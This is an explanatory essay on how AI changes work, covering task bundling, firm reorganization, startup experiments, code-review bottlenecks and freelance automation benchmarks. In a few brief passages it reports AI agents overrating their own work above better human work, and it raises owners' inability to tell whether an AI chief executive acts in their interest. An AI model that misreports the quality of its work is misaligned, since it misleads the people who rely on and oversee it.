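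AI can also change jobs without automating any task. If AI wrote a good summary of each claim for the next employee, less knowledge would be lost when the claim was passed on, so an insurer could divide the work differently.

Gans finds that a small shift in the boundary between two jobs barely affects costs when the boundary is already near its best position. This complicates the case for reorganization, because gradual progress in AI can noticeably change the tasks in people's jobs while saving their employers almost nothing. If so, new job descriptions are poor evidence that a firm has gained from reorganizing. Abrupt changes come from standard interfaces or from a change in the number of different jobs.

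Gans's first version, from May 2026, also criticized the way economists usually measure AI's effect on wages, which is to compare the pay of more and less exposed workers and assume that their jobs have not changed. Gans argued that this method can get the sign of the effect wrong and that the error can go in either direction. The abstract of the current version omits this claim and says only that wages follow a job's most expert task, as long as the market price of expertise stays the same. Gans's essay for EIG makes a milder claim, that the estimates can be too high or too low depending on whether firms split or combine jobs.

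The underlying problem does not depend on the model. Suppose ten radiologists earn 100 each. When AI starts to read the images, five concentrate on advising other doctors and earn 130, and the other five monitor the software and earn 60. If statisticians still count all ten as radiologists, the average radiologist's wage has fallen by 5%. If they reclassify the five who monitor the software as technicians, it has risen by 30%.

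Automating similar tasks can affect two jobs differently. Computers took over routine arithmetic and record checking from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found that accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell (reported in Harford 2025, *Whose job is safe from AI?*). In their account, the outcome depends on whether the machine takes a job's least expert tasks or its most expert ones. Accounting clerks kept the harder work, such as solving problems, so fewer people qualified for the job. Wages can therefore rise while employment falls, whereas a job that loses its expert tasks can employ more people at lower pay.

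Some jobs may be hard to divide. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard it is to separate their tasks. If it is easy, AI takes over some of the tasks and leaves the person a narrower job, and workers lose out if customers buy little more at lower prices. If it is hard, AI helps with the work but the person stays. According to a Princeton summary of a talk by Garicano, tasks can be hard to separate because, for example, they must be done at the same time or an employer can measure only their combined results. The talk's example was radiologists, who are still in record demand although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them. The idea helps forecasters only if they can identify indivisible jobs in advance, since it is easy to call a job indivisible after it has survived.

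There is little direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks that employers want from one person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared ChatGPT use with the projects clients post on Upwork. Under simple substitution, categories more common in ChatGPT use than in Upwork's 2023 postings would lose share on Upwork, and the rest would gain. This pattern held in 43 of 63 categories, including content writing, which declined sharply, and video and animation, which grew. The other 20 categories moved the opposite way.

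Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings for the same kind of work in the same month. This is consistent with AI changing which tasks make up a job, but the budgets may also be higher because the projects are bigger, as when a client wants a chatbot connected to a sales system. Freelance projects are also easier to redefine than permanent jobs, and both companies have a commercial interest in AI creating work for people.

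### Errors in both directions

The models give good reasons to distrust a forecast made by adding up tasks, but no single way to correct it. Such a forecast overstates job losses if people use the time they save to do better work and customers respond by buying more. It understates them if firms automate steps that AI does badly in isolation because those steps are part of a longer automated chain, or if a firm has only one or two tasks left to automate before it can do without the worker. This partly supports the claim that task-based forecasts mislead, because they can be badly wrong about both the size and the timing of the effect on jobs. But nobody can tell the direction of the error without knowing the order of the tasks, the cost of checking and how customers will respond. Gans still recommends exposure scores as a starting point for forecasts.

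AI can still substitute for workers in models that do more than add up tasks. In the O-ring and chain examples, a unit of output takes fewer human hours whenever AI is worth using. In the example with hand-offs, it can take more, because once a task needs less skill, the cheapest plan may use more workers and more hours of handing over. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, their chain-using firms add up to a standard formula for the whole economy, in which capital, people who do work by hand and people who manage AI can partly replace one another. No firm in the model replaces one kind of labor with another as prices change, but the overall mix shifts because AI becomes worthwhile for different firms. Economists can therefore keep using such formulas for national forecasts, but the parameters depend on how firms arrange work, which national data cannot show.

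The models also don't imply that employment is safe. In Gans's model, a senior job can survive because its tasks are hard to separate, while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears. This is consistent with the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but so are other explanations. In the O-ring model, a worker keeps a job only while there are tasks that machines do too badly or too expensively. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automation can eventually reach every task, even when the tasks depend on one another, so a bottleneck may protect workers only temporarily.

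## What firms have changed since adopting AI

If the models of chained and bundled tasks are right, how much a firm gains from AI depends on how it arranges work around the technology. Since 2025, researchers have had enough data from firms to start testing this, along with the broader idea that AI's main effects will come through reorganization.

Established firms have mostly begun by giving AI to people in their existing jobs. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined over 17 million messages sent to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organizations, at 1,764 organizations six months after each had adopted it. People in all kinds of jobs used it, most often for writing, communication and pulling information together, and early-career staff sent many more messages than their seniors. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text it produced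 rose sevenfold overall and about fourfold at organizations that already had it. These figures measure use, which can grow long before a firm's output does. Chatterji and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows.

An earlier experiment suggests what happens when firms give workers an AI tool without changing how they work. *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle* describes a six-month randomized trial of Microsoft's Copilot, built into email, documents and meetings, among 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Workers with Copilot spent less time on email, which they can speed up on their own, but as much time as before in meetings, which they cannot shorten unless their colleagues agree. The trial used an early Copilot that could not carry out long tasks, so it is weak evidence about today's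 agents.

### An experiment with 515 startups

The best evidence that reorganizing matters comes from an online startup program that the business school INSEAD began in September 2025. Kim, Kim and Koning, who describe the experiment in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), registered their plan in advance. A computer randomly assigned the startups to two groups, balanced by continent, business progress and existing use of AI. Both groups received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and other tools, and three hours of technical training a week.

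In weekly one-hour workshops, the control group studied ordinary startup methods, such as how to define an ideal customer, while the treated group studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes several of these companies, including FazeShift, which collects payments for other businesses. Clerks usually do this work in eight steps, moving data by hand between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI do all eight steps and left people only the cases the AI flagged.

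The working paper *Mapping AI into Production* covers 515 startups, 255 of them in the treated group. Treated startups found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. The two groups used AI about equally for writing and research, and the extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. The paper also reports that treated startups completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

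The revenue figure is much less certain than the 44%. The number of AI uses was one of three main outcomes in the registered plan, while revenue was a secondary one. Startup revenue is also very uneven, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose that five of ten startups earn nothing, four earn $10,000 and one earns $60,000, for an average of $10,000. If the top one earned $150,000 instead, the average would be 1.9 times as high, even though the other nine earned no more than before. The real gains were probably less concentrated than that, and the registered plan included capping extreme financial figures. But thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post written partly with AI, that 46.6% of treated startups had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of the control group. That is hard to reconcile with the result on paying customers, unless some founders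 counted customers who had signed up but not yet paid.

Treated startups also wanted 39.5% less outside capital. Buteau explains in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that this measures how much founders intended to ask investors for, and that the difference was about $220,000. The startups' demand for labor did not change. Kim and colleagues planned to measure it by counting the kinds of skill founders expected to advertise for, so this result also concerns plans. The typical team had four people and the program lasted about ten weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether reorganizing around AI creates or destroys jobs.

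The study also mixes reorganization with substitution, because the researchers counted uses of AI and some of those simply replaced workers. One startup replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used an AI agent as its clinical affairs specialist. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules. The startup redesigned a whole chain of work, but the modules also fill four familiar jobs. The researchers did not measure errors or work quality, which matter most where no expert checks the AI.

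Still, the experiment changed only what founders knew about using the technology, which few other studies have done. The lesson may not carry over to older companies, which have to replace an existing way of working. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American factories using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI. Factories that adopted AI at first became less productive and less profitable, shed workers and accumulated unfinished goods, and gained only later. Older businesses had the largest early losses. Ten weeks may be long enough for a four-person startup to benefit, since it has little to lose in this way, but far too short for an insurer.

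### Startups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies companies organized around AI from the start. Its main sample is nearly 2,900 startups that went through the American accelerator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, about a third of which labelled themselves AI companies. These averaged about 13 employees and the others 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Most of that gap came from differences in industry and founding date. Compared with startups from the same industry and cohort, AI companies were 25% smaller, and in a broader sample of American startups they were 12% smaller.

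The AI companies were also organized differently from comparable startups. Managers and entry-level workers each made up a share of staff about 15% lower, engineers made up a larger share, and the hierarchy was half a level flatter on a seven-level scale. Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally, but the AI companies had fewer employees, so their value per employee was higher.

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could produce this pattern. Employees can use AI tools in their work, or the company can build AI into what it sells. For example, an agency that makes presentations for clients could give its designers AI tools. They would work faster, but people would still have to discuss, design and revise each order. Gamma instead sells software that lets customers make presentations themselves by typing a request. According to Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm*, Gamma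 has a team of roughly 30 and millions of users.

Kim and Koning found that startups with AI in their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable startups. Startups that named tools such as ChatGPT or Cursor in their job advertisements were no smaller once the study allowed for other differences. AI startups named such tools 2.6 times as often as other startups. Job advertisements are a rough guide to what employees use, and many people at non-AI startups used the same tools, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the tools on company size.

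Gamma's customers are like the office workers in Choudary's example who began typing their own documents. They do the work themselves, so an agency could lose its designers without ever adopting AI. A study of AI companies alone would find a small, flat organization and miss the jobs lost at the agency.

These findings are correlations, because founders were not randomly assigned to build AI products. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, AI startups' hires are especially likely to be male, to live in Silicon Valley and to have attended elite universities. Companies that recruit this way might have stayed small and senior whatever they sold. The Y Combinator companies also chose the AI label themselves, and some may have done so to attract investors, which would raise valuations without raising output. Most importantly, none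 of these findings required an existing company to change. The study supports the idea that companies designed around AI look different, but provides no evidence that a company with 5,000 employees and six layers of managers can become one.

### Where software work gets stuck

Software developers adopted AI early, and their tools record each step of the work. Developers save their code in batches called commits. When a change is ready, they submit it as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The team periodically packages the product as a release that users can install.

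Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer a year earlier. They estimated the effect of adopting three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone:

| Measure of a developer's work | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
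|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Each later stage still needs people, and their time limits what comes out. Demirer, Musolff and Yang express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and it is zero when neither can replace the other at all. With code c and human effort h, both starting at 1 and equally important (an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple), a stage with this elasticity produces:

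output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code and people work as before, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. To get more than that, a firm has to speed up the human part of the work or remove it.

There may be another bottleneck after release. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store has risen quickly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not increased, and a growing share of apps attracts almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is probably where much of the new code goes. The small businesses that Newport interviewed, for instance, would never publish the rough tools that AI wrote for them.

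A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), used internal records from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their pull requests within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not merely splitting their work into smaller pieces.

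The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with use. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once, so they cannot tell how much of it came from AI. The company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending, and by the end it was paying $856 per developer a month for Claude Code, its main coding tool.

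The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle and could not keep up. The company handed much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial, as the share of pull requests on which human reviewers left written comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

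Open-source projects have so far kept more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects, where the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but for the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50% before agents were in use to below 30%.

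The company's experience only partly supports the reorganization argument. Its developers produced much more while staying in the same jobs, which contradicts the idea that large gains come only after a redesign. But the extra pull requests would have piled up if the company had not changed how it reviewed them. At first it kept the old sequence of writing, reviewing and merging, and gave the reviewing to a machine, which is substitution. Later it approved some changes automatically, which removed a hand-off between people and so changed the process itself. The new review methods reached all developers at the same time, so any gain from them is in the part of the doubling that He and colleagues cannot explain. The estimated gain from AI was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Electric motors were similarly more useful in new factory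 buildings than in old ones.

### Block

Dorsey and Botha justify Block's plan to operate without middle managers with a history that starts in the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups formed a century under a centurion, and the pattern continued up to a legion of about 5,000. One person can direct only about three to eight others, so each level collected information from the one below and passed orders down. Prussia later trained staff officers to process information for its generals. In the nineteenth century, US Army officers took these methods to the railroads, one of which drew the first organization chart.

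Dorsey and Botha argue that companies need layers of managers mainly to carry information. They think AI can take over that job at Block because its employees work remotely, so their decisions, designs and code already exist as digital records. A second system would track customers through their payments on Block's Cash App and Square services. If it detected that a restaurant was heading for its usual seasonal cash shortage, it could offer a loan before the owner asked, without anyone having planned that product.

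Dorsey and Botha's history is selective. Managers also settle disputes, divide up money and take responsibility when something fails, and better information does not remove the need for that work. Telephones and email also sped up the flow of information, yet large companies kept their managers. Dorsey and Botha mention that Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, and that Valve, a game company without a formal hierarchy, had trouble extending its model beyond a few hundred people. They blame the lack of a technology that could coordinate the work, but both companies would have had the same difficulties if hierarchies also did work that has little to do with information.

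The February layoffs left Block with just under 6,000 employees. By Dorsey and Botha's description, the system meant to replace its managers was still at an early stage, so the cuts cannot be a result of that system working. The layoffs also reversed part of an earlier expansion, since the company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019. Dorsey's claim of faster product development is his own assessment. Profits are not a good test yet either, because a company saves on wages immediately, while mistakes caused by losing experienced staff can take years to appear.

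Dorsey and Botha both have a stake in the argument. Dorsey runs Block, and Botha is a longtime Block director and an investor at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that published the essay and backed Block early on. If other businesses adopt the idea, Block will look like a pioneer rather than a company that made deep cuts. Independent evidence would include Block's output per employee, its service failures, and how many of the eliminated jobs it has to refill.

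### Entry-level and white-collar hiring

HCAMag lists Block and Salesforce among the many companies that have linked job cuts to AI. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs, and its chief executive said it needed "less heads with AI". Such announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because investors would rather hear about AI than about falling demand or past overhiring.

Payroll and résumé data are more reliable. The Stanford study that found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations compared jobs within the same firms, so a firm-wide slump cannot explain the gap, though earlier overhiring of young programmers could. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard reached a similar result in 2025 with résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for people to bring in generative AI went on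 to employ fewer junior workers than other firms did, while their senior employment kept growing. The difference in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

A fall in junior hiring could mean either that AI has substituted for workers or that firms have reorganized. Suppose a company has two senior analysts and four juniors who prepare their data. If AI prepares the data and passes it to the analysts as the juniors did, that is substitution. If each analyst now carries out whole projects with AI and nobody hands over data, the company has reorganized. The payroll has four fewer juniors either way. Heavy use of ChatGPT Enterprise by early-career staff also doesn't show which has happened. It suggests that AI suits juniors' tasks, but an employer could respond by expecting more from each junior or by having seniors use the AI themselves.

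Startups provide slightly better evidence of reorganization, because jobs there seem to be moving between firms. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research in which existing startups lost jobs but founders created more startups, each with fewer workers, so total startup employment did not change. Venture capital firms that concentrate on the industries most affected by AI also made about 8% more investments, with first rounds about 12% smaller. A forecast of how many tasks AI can take over would not have predicted this change in how an industry divides its work among firms. But startups employ a small share of office workers, so their total employment is weak evidence about insurers or banks.

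For white-collar work in general, the data fit substitution and reorganization about equally well, and part of the decline in junior hiring may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic just as ChatGPT appeared. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording, before and after a firm adopts AI, what the remaining employees do, who hands work to whom and how many people each manager supervises, but most payroll records include none of this.

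## The case that AI will replace whole workers anyway

People did all the reorganizing that followed the tank, the aircraft carrier and the electric motor. A tank needed a crew, and officers had to write its doctrine and decide which troops would fight beside it. Advanced AI may be able to operate the equipment, manage the operation and design the unit. If it can, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how many people an organization will need after it adapts.

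Writers who expect AI to replace people outright disagree about how it will happen. AI could fill existing posts one at a time, or new firms could emerge with no human staff. AI could also design and test new organizations so quickly that reorganizing, which took factories decades, would take months.

### The drop-in remote worker

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the best-known account of the drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that joins a company, is onboarded like any new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can work independently for weeks to finish a large project. Aschenbrenner thought the chatbots of 2024 fell short partly because they could not use a computer as a person does, or work coherently on anything that would take a person more than a few minutes. He expected AI companies to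 fix these problems, and AI to be able to do nearly every remote job by 2027.

Aschenbrenner agrees with the advocates of reorganization about weaker models. To benefit from them, a firm has to change its workflows and build software around them, which he calls "schlep". The drop-in worker would need much less of this. If it arrives before firms have finished adapting to the weaker models, the gains could come in a sudden jump, which he compares to a sonic boom.

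So small gains at firms that merely add AI to existing jobs fit Aschenbrenner's view as well as the opposite one. Watching the same firms when a much better model arrives would be more informative. If reorganization is essential, an insurer that has kept its old procedures should still gain little. If Aschenbrenner is right, it should gain a great deal, and a competitor that spent three years rebuilding around weaker AI would have little advantage over it.

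Even if AI were a perfect drop-in worker, an organization that used it would probably change before long. An insurer passes a claim through five employees partly because each knows a different part of the work. If one AI system could fill all five posts, the insurer would soon merge the steps, except where it wanted an independent check. But the five employees would have left by then, too early to move into the new jobs that the reorganization created.

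### Firms with no human staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers whole companies rather than single jobs. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He thinks most people picture such AI as a very smart assistant for everyone and overlook the advantages it gains from being digital. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

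The main advantage of AI workers is that they can be copied. A firm that wants another excellent engineer has to find and train one, but it could make as many copies of an AI engineer as its computers could run. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every code change themselves. Patel thinks such copies would have no private interests to put ahead of the company's. They would also send what they learned back to a central model, much as Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the AI chief executive alone, to simulate the results of different strategies.

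Patel expects companies made of software to improve through competition faster than companies staffed by people. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations do not clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, and people cannot be copied. A company made of software could copy its most successful division into a new market.

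This scenario fits the claim that AI's main effects will come through reorganization, since the Google that Patel imagines is restructured from top to bottom. But in his scenario, the reorganization is how people lose their jobs. Armies likewise had to build new supply and repair services before engines could replace nearly all their horses.

Patel sees limits to the idea. Shareholders would know as little as they do now, while their AI chief executive would know everything, so the conflict of interest between owners and managers would get worse. He also expects markets to remain necessary, because a very large firm could become extremely efficient at carrying out plans that no longer match what customers want.

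AI can already do some of what replacing whole workers would require. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026, reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or smaller models that each do part of a job. Automating physical work is further off. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Firms then automate nearly all their management, but many keep people for physical tasks until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. This order of events is a guess, and it is the reverse of what most people would have expected in the age of factory robots.

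### Redesign without the delay

The case for reorganization relies on delay, because firms have always needed time to work out and introduce new ways of working. AI could shorten that delay, since a firm staffed by AI would not have to retrain anyone or persuade managers to give up their departments. It could also run several versions of a department side by side and, as Patel suggests, give more money and computing power to those that do best.

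How much time this would save depends on what caused the delay. Engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory long before most owners built one, so a faster designer would have saved little time there. In 1942, by contrast, the US Navy had the carriers but lacked a good way of using them together, and an AI that could test many formations in simulation might have found one sooner than its admirals did.

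Some delays would remain even for a company made of software. In an afternoon, an AI system could propose a hundred ways of handling claims, but the insurer would still have to wait months to learn how many customers disputed the payments. It would also have to wait for regulators, landlords and business partners. A software company's advantage would be largest in businesses that learn quickly whether a change has worked, such as online advertising, and smallest in businesses like life insurance.

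### Testing AI on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the most direct test of whether AI can take over whole pieces of remote work. It collects 240 projects, most of which professionals had already done for clients through online freelance platforms. They include 3D product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200 and the average $633.

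An AI agent receives the same written brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges agreed about 94% of the time, although agreement was easy because nearly every project failed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Judges found that 46% of all AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects.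 The previous version, Fable 5.1, had passed 17.9%.

Part of this improvement came from how the agents were set up, not from better models. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget. It also added a second AI agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and the critic improved the results. Adding a critic is a small reorganization, but it takes place entirely among AI agents and requires no change from the client.

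The index tests AI under conditions close to ideal for a drop-in worker. Freelance projects come with a brief, a price and a deadline, so a client can switch to AI without changing its own organization. The professionals also supplied the briefs, so nothing important was missing, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with the client or belonging to a team, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI could hold an ordinary job. The test may be too strict in one respect, because freelancers who sell samples of their past work probably choose good ones.

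Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work is closer to employment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes regular staff tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The model has to find background information and use the right tools, and Epoch's staff grade the result by the standard they apply to one another. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. In November, Hong reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two models scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

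None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. Their average of 82% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that meets each of ten separate requirements 82% of the time would produce a report that meets all ten only about 14% of the time. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. Epoch is a small research group judging work in its own specialty, so its staff may notice faults that another employer would accept.

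The models' failures matter for the more ambitious versions of the replacement case. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings, all of which would handicap an AI trying to invent a new kind of organization. They also rated their own output above better human work, so an AI managing other AIs might not notice bad work. The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of these projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 had made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see this.

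### Why firms might keep people

Some economists think firms would keep employing people even alongside superhuman AI. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* starts with the cost of computing power. If there is too little computing power to do everything, firms will use it where AI's advantage over people is greatest and leave other work to people, even if AI does that work better too. This is the principle of comparative advantage.

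Suppose a person can settle four claims an hour, and AI can settle 40 with an hour of computing. The most an insurer would pay the person is:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of computing × 4/40

If drug companies have bid up the price of computing to $500 an hour, AI costs $12.50 a claim, and the insurer would pay up to $50 an hour for a person who handles four claims an hour. If the price falls to $20, AI costs 50 cents a claim, and the insurer would pay that person at most $2 an hour. Comparative advantage may guarantee that there is something for a person to do, but the wage could still be too low to live on.

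Serôdio's other argument is about why firms exist. In early industrial England, merchants sent wool to weavers in their cottages and paid by the piece. A merchant could set a price per yard in a contract but could not specify how to set up a new machine or train a beginner. Factories took over because they brought such work under one roof. An employer pays a fixed wage for the right to direct work that nobody can describe in advance. Serôdio adds that AI cannot remove this problem by writing better contracts, because each side knows things about its own effort and intentions that the other cannot check. Employees also have unwritten knowledge, and they hide more of it when they learn that their employer will use it to train AI.

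These are good reasons for firms to employ the people they need instead of hiring contractors, but they don't show that firms will still need people. A firm can direct an AI agent day to day, as it directs an employee, without a contract for every task. Serôdio concedes that if AI is a perfect substitute for people and cheap enough, wages and employment fall to zero. The remaining argument is that replacing all labor would mean rebuilding the economy's institutions, which has always been slow. This argument is much weaker for new firms that start without employees.

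*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models the case between these extremes, where AI can work alone but some people still know more than it does. In the model, workers try to solve problems first and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable problem solvers. Suppose each worker handles 40 problems a week and passes on ten, each of which takes half an hour of a problem solver's time. A problem solver with a 40-hour week can then support eight workers. If the workers knew more and passed on only four problems each, the problem solver could support 20.

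AI changes who does which job. If it knows as much as routine workers, it takes over routine work. The best problem solvers move to supervising AI, and the most knowledgeable routine workers replace them. The remaining routine workers know less, so they need more help, which now comes from less knowledgeable problem solvers. If AI knows as much as the problem solvers, people ask AI for help instead, and the least knowledgeable problem solvers move into routine work.

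| Kind of AI | Effect on firms and output | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as routine workers | Smaller, less productive firms | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as problem solvers | Larger, more productive firms | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Can only give advice | Lower total output than with AI that works alone | The least knowledgeable gain most |

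In experiments where workers use AI as an assistant, the least skilled usually gain the most, while studies of firms suggest that AI favors skilled staff. Ide and Talamàs argue that the experiments resemble the case in their model where AI only gives advice, and that the firms resemble the case where it does routine work on its own. The recent fall in hiring of junior staff is consistent with their reading of the firms. But their model cannot produce mass unemployment, because everyone in it finds some role. It also assumes that people's time is scarcer than computing power, whereas Serôdio's first argument depends on the opposite.

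*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that adds the expected cost of errors, legal breaches and damage to its reputation before it compares people with AI. Suppose a person decides a claim for $40 and AI does it for $5, but AI wrongly refuses one claim in 100 and each wrong refusal costs the insurer $4,000. AI then costs $45 per claim, so the person keeps the job. If AI wrongly refuses only one claim in 200, it costs $25 and the insurer moves all the claims to AI at once. In the model, a mix of people and AI lasts only if a rule requires some human involvement, the costs happen to be equal or the risks differ from task to task.

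Some customers also want a person for reasons other than performance. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still pay to watch human champions. The same may be true of some teaching, care, worship and live music. The preference is weaker where customers only want the result, as with bank tellers.

### When AI does every task better and more cheaply

Most of these arguments depend on people remaining better at something. When a job's tasks are hard to separate, the worker keeps the job only until AI can do all of them. After that, the difficulty of separating them is a reason to give AI the whole job. New kinds of work offer no lasting protection either. The calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took next. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI with general skills could do those jobs too.

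Human workers would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks as long as computing power was scarce, though the claims example shows how low their wages might be. Aschenbrenner expected that AI companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers soon after AI reached human level. Demand for computing power might grow as fast as the supply, but nobody can say in advance whether it will.

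Legal requirements and the wish for human company would remain in full, because neither depends on how well AI does the work. A law requiring a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions applies however good the AI is. But one doctor could sign for thousands of patients, and a company board needs only a few members, so accountability can preserve a human role without preserving many jobs. Lawmakers can also change the requirements. Customers' preference for human company could support more jobs, since a person cannot divide an hour of attention among thousands of customers without losing what they are paying for. The number of jobs would depend on how much of their income people spend on that attention.

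Trust is harder to classify. Owners who cannot tell whether an AI chief executive is acting in their interest have a reason to keep people in charge, and Patel's worry about shareholders supports Serôdio on this point. That reason would remain even if AI did cheaper and better work, because the owners cannot judge the work for themselves.

### Capability, cost and speed

By late 2026 AI could do about two-fifths of a set of self-contained freelance projects, but it could do none of Epoch's tasks as well as an employee. These results support the replacement case for work that clients already buy by the piece, and the reorganization case for most salaried jobs. The length of a job is a poor guide to whether AI will take it over next. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate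 on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

Passing the quality test is not enough if AI costs too much. Suppose a client pays for an AI attempt and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The attempt saves money on average only if:

freelancer's price > cost of the attempt ÷ chance of success

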